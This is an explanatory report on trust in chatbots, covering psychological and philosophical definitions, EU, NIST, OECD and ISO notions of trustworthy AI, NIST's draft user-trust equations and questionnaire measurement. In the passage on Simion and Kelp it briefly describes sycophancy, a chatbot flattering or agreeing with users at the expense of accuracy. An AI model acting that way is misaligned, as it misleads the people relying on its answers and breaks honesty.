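# Trust in conversational AI: how it is defined and measured, and where regulation and user behaviour diverge

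## What does it mean to trust a chatbot?

Trust in conversational AI is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a chatbot because they expect it to serve them well. A chatbot, or conversational AI system, answers people in natural language over one or more turns. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of a given text. By mid-2025, ChatGPT alone reached roughly 700 million people a week (Jaidka and Cai, 2026, *Why we believe chatbots*).

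When regulators write about trust in chatbots, they mostly describe properties that a system or its provider should have. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study trust as an attitude or action of the user, which may or may not follow from those properties.

### The basic terms

Jaidka and Cai mention a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after acting on a chatbot's dietary suggestion. The case shows that the patient relied on the chatbot, meaning that they acted on its output, but not that they trusted it. People who are in a hurry or have no alternative also rely on things they do not trust. *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, from the German research institute bidt, gives the example of an employee who has one day to make a promotional video and little idea how, has a generative tool make it, and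 posts the result under their own name. The deadline explains this behaviour at least as well as trust does.

If the patient did trust the chatbot, they probably judged it to be knowledgeable about diet. This judgement is called perceived trustworthiness. Trustworthiness itself is the set of properties of a system, or of its provider, that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The patient's perception was wrong on this question. Yet they might have used the same chatbot for months to convert recipe measures without coming to harm, so no single level of trust in it would have been right. Calibrated trust varies with the system's reliability for the task at hand. Over-reliance is accepting output that one should have rejected. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, such as ignoring a correct warning about bromide because it came from a machine.

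Researchers measure trust either by asking people about it (stated trust) or by inferring it from what people do, such as whether they follow advice or check it. What counts as trust also depends on the definition. Jaidka and Cai define trust in a chatbot as the willingness to accept and act on its outputs without independent verification. By that definition, a nurse who looks up every dose shows little trust, even if the nurse fully expects the chatbot to be right and checks only because a mistake could kill someone.

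### Trust between people

Most psychological work on trust in machines starts from definitions of trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting person expects the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau and colleagues, 1998) compares usage across psychology, sociology, economics and organisational research and reaches a similar definition, a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. It adds that trust requires perceived risk and interdependence. Trust is therefore relevant when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, but hardly so when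 they ask for a limerick, since they have nothing to lose.

Mayer and colleagues separated trust from the judgements that feed it:

- Ability is the group of skills that gives a party influence within some specific domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting person believes that the other wants to do them good, apart from any self-centred profit motive.
- Integrity is the perception that the other holds to principles the trusting person finds acceptable.

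Trust also depends on a person's general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person. Someone can have some of the qualities that earn trust and lack others. A well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works can damage a protégé's career, and an able, honest mentor with no attachment to the protégé may use a confided mistake in whatever way helps the company most.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, people take a risk only when they act on their trust, and they act only if that trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. Two users who trust a chatbot equally can therefore behave differently if one is drafting a birthday speech and the other is working out a child's dose of medicine. Mayer and colleagues also thought the question "Do you trust them?" was incomplete without "trust them to do what?"

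It is less clear how far the model applies to machines. Mayer and colleagues limited it to trust in an identifiable party whom the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition". They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. By this wording, the model covers a chatbot only if the user perceives it as having volition. As bidt points out, users do judge AI systems on their ability, benevolence and integrity, although the systems have no intentions or ethical principles of their own.

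Benevolence is the hardest component of trust to apply to chatbots. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys them. If that is right, a warm tone is poor evidence of benevolence, which depends on whether the organisation's interests coincide with the user's.

### Trust in automation

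Pilots, ships' officers and plant operators had to decide how far to trust machines long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews the research on them, starting with examples of what human-factors researchers call misuse (inappropriate reliance on automation) and disuse (rejection of useful automation). Pilots left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

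Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer's "willingness" is closer to an intention. Lee and See drew on a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. If trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, then workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a controller completely but never switch it on, because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

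They wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust, which often means less trust. Calibration, in their terms, is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in a system's capability barely change trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to one function or one moment instead of the whole system. A chatbot user with specific trust would accept its grammar corrections, look up its legal citations, and become warier if the answers got worse during a long conversation.

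Lee and See also divided the information on which people can base their trust into three kinds: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. Trust based on only one of them tends to be fragile. In Lee and See's account, trust also depends on feelings, which influence analysis more than analysis influences them.

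Purpose transfers least well from people to machines, because automation has no intentions. Lee and See answered that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and added that people may impute motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan which shows that a partner's apparent identity can matter even when its behaviour does not change. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. In both cases, the same automatic controller ran the pump. Participants' trust was a better predictor of whether they handed control to the "machine" than of whether they handed it to the "person". With the supposed person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they themselves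 appeared.

A decade later, a review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also titled *Trust in automation*, covered 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted the sources of variation in trust into layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. For a self-driving car, these include the weather, the manoeuvre and the driver's self-confidence, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. Some of it exists before first use, through brand and reputation, and the rest changes with use.

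Being disposed to trust is different from being gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, applied the idea of learned trust to conversation. They had 132 students in Shanghai decide, over seven rounds, how many of 100 virtual coins to invest through a chatbot that advised them. They arranged for losses in the fourth and sixth rounds. Investment stayed steadier through the losses when the chatbot spoke as a friend than when it spoke as a servant. A research assistant typed the chatbot's lines, so the experiment is evidence about how people react to a conversational role, not about the errors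 of a real model.

### Where chatbots strain the account

An autopilot has a specific job. Its operators learn roughly what it can do through formal training, operating procedures and certification, as Gulati and Oliver point out. Chatbot users get none of these by default, and they can ask the same chatbot about tax, chest pain and French verbs. This makes calibration, the match between trust and capability, harder to define as well as harder to achieve, because capability depends on the task and a chatbot has no fixed list of tasks.

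The system may also change. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust in a technology that has worked well for a long time as naive, because that trust rests only on the assumption that the future will be like the past. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) note in *The User-In-Context Framework* that companies can update a model without the user's knowledge. Chatbots with memory also adapt to the user, and Fabes et al. argue that by the five-hundredth conversation the user is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the tenth.

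Then there is the social side of the exchange. Operators in industry seldom see a controller as someone. In experiments from the 1990s, which Fabes and colleagues summarise, people returned a computer's politeness and favoured computers on their own "team", even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. Those computers followed fixed rules and usually met each participant once. Chatbots give far more occasion for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as intentions or feelings to a system. Gulati and Oliver add it to the older problem of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is evidence against its output. (The cues that encourage people to trust a chatbot, such as fluency and warmth, have a large experimental literature of their own.)

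Errors are also hard to see. A badly worded query to a search engine returns visibly poor results, and the user tries again. Jaidka and Cai argue that a chatbot instead combines the search into one answer, with little sign that the wording was at fault. It may state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. They cite an expert review of answers to medical licensing questions by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in which some fluent responses contained errors that only a reader with medical knowledge could catch. This interferes with learned trust, because experience corrects trust only if people find out when the system has failed them.

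Gulati and Oliver conclude that people often trust a chatbot more than they would an industrial machine, come to trust it sooner, and match their trust less well to what it can do. They infer this from known cognitive biases and do not compare the two directly. Lee and See's own cases are another reason to be careful about the contrast. The pilots of the A320 were trained professionals, and the Royal Majesty's navigation error went uncorrected for a full day, so neither training nor a well-defined task guarantees that people will notice a failure. Calibration, resolution and specificity still apply to chatbots, but much of the support that helped operators achieve them is missing.

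### The objects of trust

Someone who says "I trust ChatGPT" may mean that they trust any of several things. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) lists the output from a particular prompt, the tool, the developers' competence and the company that provides the tool. In *Is it time for a unified approach to trust and AI?*, Theo Lynn of Dublin City University includes regulators among the parties to consider. Lynn also observes that the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI never define trust.

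A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A user may think a model is excellent but not want the company to hold their medical history. Another may have no opinion of the model but assume that no government would let a dangerous product reach so many people. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues trace the distinction to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who separated trust in a person one knows from trust in an institution such as law, money or science. Anthony Giddens later described how the two interact. Patients may trust a doctor because they trust the hospital, or trust one doctor there even though they distrust the hospital.

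Institutional trust is often reasonable. Most people cannot test a medicine or inspect an aircraft, so they rely on regulation, licensing and audit. Jaidka and Cai argue that trust in a chatbot's answers has no comparable backing, because the cues users rely on come from the same system that wrote the answer. But they also report that trust in a familiar platform can transfer to its embedded chatbot, and that users of institutional or branded platforms often assume some oversight of what the chatbot tells them.

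### Trust or only reliance?

Many philosophers would say that the patient with bromide poisoning never trusted the chatbot, because nobody can trust a machine. The argument goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone whose alarm clock fails to ring is disappointed, but if a friend promised to wake them and did not bother, they have a moral complaint. In this view, trust includes an expectation about what the other party owes us, while reliance is only a prediction.

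Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that AI meets some of the conditions for trust but not others. Someone who trusts another party to do something is confident that it will, believes it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet these conditions. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other party acts out of goodwill or commitment to the relationship. Ryan argues that AI fails here because it has no emotive states and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. A "rational" account of trust leaves out motives and treats trust as a calculation of what the other party will do. AI satisfies that account, but Ryan considers it a description of reliance.

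Ryan was writing about narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, and today's chatbots are much more general. That does not obviously weaken the argument, which depends on whether a system can feel and be held responsible, not on how many tasks it can do. Ryan's practical worry is that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who build and deploy it. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues similarly argue that people should rely on a system if it is reliable, but reserve trust for its designers, developers and deployers, who can answer for failures.

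One reply appeals to ordinary language. People often say that they trust their own nearly new, well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. If machines cannot be objects of trust, all these people are mistaken about their own attitudes. *Trustworthy AI* (2024) counts the need to explain away such a common mistake against the betrayal view. A defender of Baier could answer that people also "trust" ice to hold their weight, and that a loose use of the word does not settle what the strict use requires. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes a middle position, arguing that machines may appear to us as something like social others and so invite a "quasi trust", which Ryan calls misplaced trust.

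Another reply is to drop goodwill from the definition. In Simion and Kelp's account, as *Beyond the algorithm* describes it, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. An artificial system's obligations come from the functions its designers intended and those that emerge from a history of successful performance. This works for a braking system, but a chatbot's two kinds of function could conflict. Its designers may intend accurate answers while its success comes partly from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. It is unclear which function would then determine the chatbot's obligation.

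Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, shifted attention from the machine's motives to the causes of the user's trust. They treat trust as the user's belief that the system will uphold a contract specifying what it should do. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it and unwarranted otherwise. The same distinction applies to distrust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses this model but acknowledges that it may oversimplify trust among people and between people and machines.

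Warrant is a stricter standard than calibration. Suppose a user trusts a chatbot's arithmetic because it sounds confident, and the arithmetic is in fact reliable. That trust is well calibrated by Lee and See's standard, since its level matches the chatbot's reliability, but it isn't warranted, because the confident tone caused it. If the next version is worse at arithmetic but sounds just as confident, the user will trust it just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted, though warranted trust should mostly be appropriate.

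The contractual account lets researchers ask whether trust in a machine is justified without first deciding whether a machine can betray anyone, but it requires a contract that specifies what the machine should do. An autopilot's contract might be to hold a given altitude. A chatbot would need a separate contract for each task, for example that a summary will add no facts to the original. Most users have never seen such a specification, and each has their own idea of what the chatbot is supposed to do.

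## What do regulators and standards bodies mean by trustworthy AI?

Chatbot users seldom have a specification of what the chatbot should do, but regulators and standards bodies have listed properties that any AI system should have, whatever its task. They call a system with those properties trustworthy.

Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), treats trustworthiness as always having three parts: B is trustworthy for person A with regard to some performance x. A bank's chatbot may be trustworthy for a customer checking opening hours, but not for the same customer choosing a pension. Official definitions describe B, the system, at length but are much vaguer about the person and the task.

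### Five official texts

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) lists them: human control and oversight, safe and robust engineering, privacy and sound handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of diverse groups, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The group also gave developers a list of questions about their own systems, such as whether they could tell if a system was making too many inaccurate predictions.

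The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, restates its aims, which are to make the EU's single market work better, encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard. Article 1 sets out these aims but does not explain what makes AI trustworthy. The Act addresses this by sorting systems by risk. It bans some practices, and high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market.

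The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the subject as a matter of managing risk. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, gives seven characteristics of trustworthy systems:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
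- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias kept in check

The other characteristics of trustworthy AI depend on validity and reliability, because a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy, however private or secure it is. NIST is now revising the framework.

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (last revised in May 2024). Its five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet; that it should respect human rights, democracy and the law, including by treating people fairly and protecting their privacy; that it should be transparent and explainable; that it should be robust, secure and safe; and that those involved should be accountable for it. Most of these principles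 are duties of the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI.

The shortest definition comes from the joint technical committee of two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), one of the committee's groups proposed in 2019 that trustworthiness is "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The committee's vocabulary, TS 5723, followed in July 2022. It defines trustworthiness for systems and their associated services, along with selected characteristics (ISO, 2022). In the US, NIST took its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from this vocabulary.

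| Text | What it sets out | Whose trust | Trust in what | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Seven requirements | Society's in general | AI systems and their social effects | Developers answer questions about their own system |
| AI Act, Article 1, 2024 | Uptake of trustworthy AI, with protection of health, safety and rights | Not stated; an earlier Commission paper mentions citizens | AI systems on the EU market | No test in Article 1; elsewhere, conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
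| NIST framework, 2023 | Seven characteristics | That of "interested parties" | An AI system in its context of use | Testing and monitoring, with metrics and thresholds chosen by people |
| OECD principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Five principles | That of everyone involved in AI or affected by it | AI systems and the organisations behind them | No test of systems; a committee reports on implementation |
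| ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022 | Ability to meet expectations verifiably | Stakeholders' | Systems and associated services | The definition requires verification but names no method |

The entries on whose trust matters are partly inferred, since the texts rarely address the question directly. "Stakeholders" is a very broad term, and the short ISO/IEC definition does not specify whose expectations come first. A bank may expect its chatbot to reduce phone calls, while a customer expects it to put them through to a person when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot that meets one expectation may fail the other. Expectations can also be mistaken. A user may expect a general chatbot to diagnose a rash as well as a dermatologist would, and it isn't obvious that failing to do so makes the chatbot untrustworthy.

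Verification is harder for chatbots than for most machines. Under the definition NIST uses, a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST also says accuracy figures should come with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. A chatbot has no fixed set of tasks, so its developers cannot list all those conditions. NIST partly allows for this by defining robustness to cover uses that developers did not anticipate.

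None of the five requires anyone to find out how much users trust a system, or whether they trust it when they should. NIST comes closest, because it wants measures of accuracy to consider how people and AI perform as a team, which would count the user's mistakes as well as the system's.

### When the EU rules apply

The requirements differ in legal force. The OECD principles are recommendations, while the AI Act is binding law that comes into application in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of these stages through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the old schedule, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union gave two main reasons for the change: technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national arrangements for assessing conformity. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of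 the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules (Article 50), and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for certain older generative systems to mark their output |
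| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

For most chatbot users, the transparency rules are the most visible part of the Act. A general chatbot is not high-risk by default, but the same technology may be when a company sells it for a use the Act lists as high-risk. The high-risk rules will not apply to such systems before December 2027, so until then the Act does not require the conformity assessments that are supposed to show that a high-risk system deserves trust.

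The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems professionally) previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Both versions cover staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, but not members of the public who use a chatbot at home.

### Claims about users

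Some of the official texts make claims about how users behave, as well as setting out how AI ought to be. Experiments on users could show that the claims about behaviour are false, but they could not count against the statements about how AI ought to be.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in paragraph 28, citing Recital 132 in the Act's preamble, that people should be able to make informed decisions about the system's output, avoid over-reliance and "calibrate their trust". The Commission's web page about the rules, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, mentions both trust and reliance, as researchers on automation do.

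Lee and See set the same aim for designers of automation in 2004. A notice would meet it if a user who read it checked a chatbot's answer about drug interactions more carefully, even if the user then trusted the chatbot less. It would fail if users ignored it or became equally suspicious of good and bad answers.

How well a notice works may depend on its wording and timing. A more basic problem is that users who read "you are talking to an AI system" learn what kind of thing they are dealing with, but not how often it is right about drug interactions, for example. To calibrate their trust, they would have to combine the notice with what they already believe about AI, which may be wrong.

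The aim of calibration also has limited legal weight. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), a legal commentary, finds that the Act has no explicit policy goal concerning human trust, whether between people or in institutions. This finding is compatible with the Commission's position, because the Commission attributes the aim of calibration to one disclosure duty, not to the Act as a whole.

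Policy bodies also link trust to adoption. The OECD describes the trustworthiness of AI systems as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". In a 2020 policy paper quoted by Laux and colleagues, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the wider uptake of AI. It wanted an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to use the technology. NIST claims that transparency increases confidence in a system. *Regulating for trust* (2023) finds the same premise, that the right regulatory strategy can shape people's trust in AI, behind the EU's efforts, the US executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI.

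Increasing uptake and calibrating trust can conflict. Suppose a chatbot translates menus well but calculates medicine doses badly. If a warning persuades people to stop asking it about doses, their trust is better calibrated but they use the chatbot less. One can reconcile the two aims by stressing that Article 1 promotes the uptake of *trustworthy* AI, and so gives no reason to want people to use a system for tasks it does badly. But then people have to be able to tell which systems deserve their trust, and for which tasks, because a general increase in trust would increase the uptake of poor systems as well as good ones.

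### NIST's draft model of user trust

NIST published a draft on users' own trust in AI, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8332), in which Stanton and Jensen (2021) started from the point that calling a system trustworthy does not make people trust it. The draft has no official standing, because NIST withdrew it on 4 January 2023 in a notice that gave no reason. It is still useful because Stanton and Jensen tried to explain how a system's technical properties might lead a person to trust it.

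They expressed trust as a product:

T = UTP × PST

T is the likelihood that a particular user will trust a particular system to do something in a particular context. UTP, or user trust potential, covers what the user brings along, such as personality, culture, age, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. PST, or perceived system trustworthiness, is the user's judgement of the system in that context. It is also a product:

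PST = UX × PTT

UX stands for user experience, mainly usability: how quickly people finish their tasks, how many errors they make and how satisfied they are. PTT, or perceived technical trustworthiness, is a sum over nine technical characteristics:

PTT = Σ p·s

For each of the nine characteristics, *p* is its pertinence, the share of importance that the user gives it, and the shares add up to 1. The other factor, *s*, is sufficiency, how good the system's measured value is for the context. Stanton and Jensen calculated it by dividing the measured value by the risk, rated from 1 (low) to 10 (high). A system that is 90% accurate therefore has a sufficiency of 0.9 for accuracy when the risk is 1, and 0.09 when the risk is 10.

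Their main example is a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10. The doctor rates the importance of each characteristic from 1 to 10. Each characteristic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all nine ratings, which is 65. Accuracy is rated 9, so its weight is 9/65, or 0.14, but Stanton and Jensen print 0.12. They also print 0.07 for a rating of 3, where the weight should be 0.05. The table uses the corrected weights.

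| Characteristic | Rating | Weight (*p*) | Measured value | Contribution (*p·s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 0.14 | 90% | 0.012 |
| Reliability | 9 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.013 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 0.14 | 85% | 0.012 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.005 |
| Security | 3 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.005 |
| Explainability | 10 | 0.15 | 75% | 0.012 |
| Safety | 10 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.013 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0.15 | 0% | 0.000 |
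| Privacy | 2 | 0.03 | 80% | 0.002 |
| Total | 65 | 1.00 | | 0.074 |

The misprints hardly affect the total, which would be 0.073 with the printed weights. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating, because she will have to take full responsibility for the diagnosis, and the system scores zero on it. Perceived technical trustworthiness still comes to 0.074 out of a possible 0.100, because it is a sum and strengths elsewhere make up for the zero.

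In the later framework, NIST instead says that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Applied strictly, that rule would leave the diagnostic system with no trustworthiness if it scored zero on accountability. NIST does not apply it that strictly. It adds that characteristics vary in importance and that not all of them matter in every setting, but accountability matters a great deal to this doctor.

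The two rules need not conflict, because one is about users' perception and the other is about the system itself. Users may well let a chatbot's strengths outweigh a serious defect, but an auditor should not. If users do this, some systems that fail an official standard will still earn considerable trust. The sum is also hard to reconcile with Stanton and Jensen's statement that the nine characteristics are "necessary but not sufficient" for user trust, because no single characteristic is necessary in their model.

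Usability (UX) instead multiplies the whole technical score. Raising UX from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the model's trust score even if none of the nine characteristics, such as accuracy or security, improves. An unusable interface reduces the trust score to zero, however good the technology is.

Because PTT is divided by risk, it cannot exceed 0.1 when the risk is 10. Even a flawless diagnostic system with a perfect interface would therefore have at most a 10% likelihood of earning the trust of the most trusting doctor, although Stanton and Jensen warned against reading the figures as literal chances. Their other example is a student who gets song recommendations from a system that is also 90% accurate. The risk is only 2, so accuracy contributes 0.092 to perceived trustworthiness, more than seven times as much as it does for the doctor. In Mayer and colleagues' model, by contrast, the doctor and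 the student could trust their systems equally, and the doctor might hold back only because more is at stake. This makes trust hard to measure from behaviour, because an observer who saw the doctor reject a recommendation could not tell which model was right.

Stanton and Jensen did not test any of this. They called the equations illustrative, assumed that the quantities were independent, and left open how to measure pertinence, sufficiency and risk. They described the doctor as a risk-averse 56-year-old with low technical competence and plenty of experience with AI, but never turned this description into a value for UTP. The draft is good evidence that people at a standards body saw user trust as a separate problem, but it does not show how users weigh the nine characteristics, or whether they consider them at all.

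### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act merged two different questions by treating a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. They infer this from the text of the proposal, which banned practices with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and used conformity assessments to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. The expert group's 2019 guidelines had already relied on the idea of acceptable harm.

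The objection is partly about who decides whether a risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement as well as a technical one. Under the proposal, developers would mostly make that judgement, and for many high-risk systems they could choose between an internal check and an outside auditor. Citizens might see the same risk very differently. A welfare office and its software supplier could accept a small rate of false fraud alerts, for example, while the people whose payments stopped might not. Laux and colleagues cite a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods as one of the public uses of automated decisions that were widely criticised and ended.

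They also question whether a favourable assessment will produce trust. Studies of other technologies find a strong correlation between trust in institutions and acceptance of risk, but it is unclear which causes which. People may accept a risk because they trust the institution that manages it. In that case, the AI Act can create trust in AI only if people already trust the Act and those who enforce it. Or people may trust the institution because they already accept the technology. In that case, their experience with AI will matter more than the assessment. Groups that have suffered discrimination may also have good reason to distrust signals that most people accept.

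Laux and colleagues argue that institutions have to maintain trustworthiness over time through controls, communication and accountability. They consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market. This objection seems especially strong for chatbots, since companies can change the model after release. It applies less to NIST, which describes trustworthiness as a spectrum and recommends continued testing or monitoring after deployment.

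The criticism has limits. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on AI in public institutions, where people often cannot choose another provider, whereas a person who pays for a chatbot subscription can cancel it. They also wrote before the Act took its final form. The Commission's test is incomplete but still relevant, because acceptable risk is part of what most people would want from a trustworthy system.

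### Trust as a selling point

Bareis puts more weight on the political uses of the word "trust", arguing that it serves as "a European selling point" in the AI Act and that the EU's regulatory framework never defines it. The EU's account therefore looks slightly circular to him: its regulation of AI is trustworthy because the EU is doing the regulating. The final Act still relies on conformity assessments by providers or third parties, and Bareis doubts that profit-seeking companies will be eager to impose demanding obligations on themselves.

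Official documents partly support the view that trustworthiness is a selling point. The OECD openly wants to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". But a requirement can have a commercial motive and still have substance, just as crash tests still measure safety when car makers advertise the results. The charge of circularity is stronger against the label "trustworthy AI" than against particular duties, because one can check whether a chatbot said it was an AI without knowing what the EU means by trust.

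Bareis is also less worried about distrust than policymakers tend to be. He thinks it is often costly but can also act as a check, for example when citizens point out badly run systems or empty rhetoric. On this view, a fall in trust is not always a policy failure.

### Could meeting the requirements lower trust?

Gulati and Oliver argue that the expert group's seven requirements "do not predict or explain" why people trust chatbots. They attribute that trust more to fluent language, apparent social presence, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. A chatbot could have all of these and still fail several of the requirements. Someone who likes its clear, friendly answers may not know who is accountable for them or where the training data came from.

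Gulati and Oliver also suggest that meeting the requirements for trustworthy AI might reduce trust. Transparency could reveal that a company had reused large amounts of personal and public data, or that the system's answers are only probably right. Information about biases and error rates could weaken the impression of competence that users form from fluent text. Gulati and Oliver therefore want separate frameworks for why users trust chatbots and for how companies should design them. They also want companies to disclose their commercial incentives, so that users know if a chatbot is promoting engagement or collecting data.

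The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. It draws on earlier research about cognitive biases and calls for empirical work to measure the gap between perceived trustworthiness and official standards. It shows how compliance might lower trust, but it doesn't establish that this happens or how large the effect is. Users' and regulators' lists also overlap somewhat. Users who value consistent replies and tools that "work" are responding, if imperfectly, to qualities related to the reliability regulators ask for.

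If the prediction is correct, it would be a problem for the claim that trustworthiness leads to adoption, but much less of one for the aim of calibration. If people learn that a chatbot often invents legal cases and then trust it less with legal questions, the disclosure has worked. It would do harm if it caused a general loss of trust that also drove people away from tasks the chatbot does well.

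Regulators can best reply that the requirements are rules for building and supervising AI, and that they can protect people who have never heard of them. Gulati and Oliver accept much of this, writing that the seven requirements aim at "warranted reliance" and were not meant to make people trust AI as they would trust another person. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* similarly describes the Act as a division of labour in matters of knowledge. Most users cannot test a high-risk system themselves, but they can look for its CE marking, the sign of conformity with EU rules, while public authorities oversee the process behind the marking.

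Regulators can narrow the gap between trust and trustworthiness by making AI systems more trustworthy, even if users' reasons for trusting them don't change. A patient who trusts a medical chatbot because it sounds kind has a poor reason, but is less likely to come to harm if the law has forced the provider to make the chatbot accurate and safe.

This reply is strongest for a system with a defined medical purpose, because an assessor can test the system against that purpose. It is weaker for a general chatbot that people also ask about their symptoms, because the chatbot may have no CE marking under the AI Act and has no single task to assess. The reply also does not cover everything that regulators have promised. The European Commission writes that disclosure should help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. That is an effect on users, and a provider could send every required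 notice without achieving it.

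## How do questionnaires measure trust, and how well do they do it?

Researchers usually measure trust in AI by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications use questionnaires to do this.

### How researchers build and judge a scale

A trust scale is a list of statements, called items, that people rate, for example from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they write several items whose ratings should rise and fall with it, then average the ratings.

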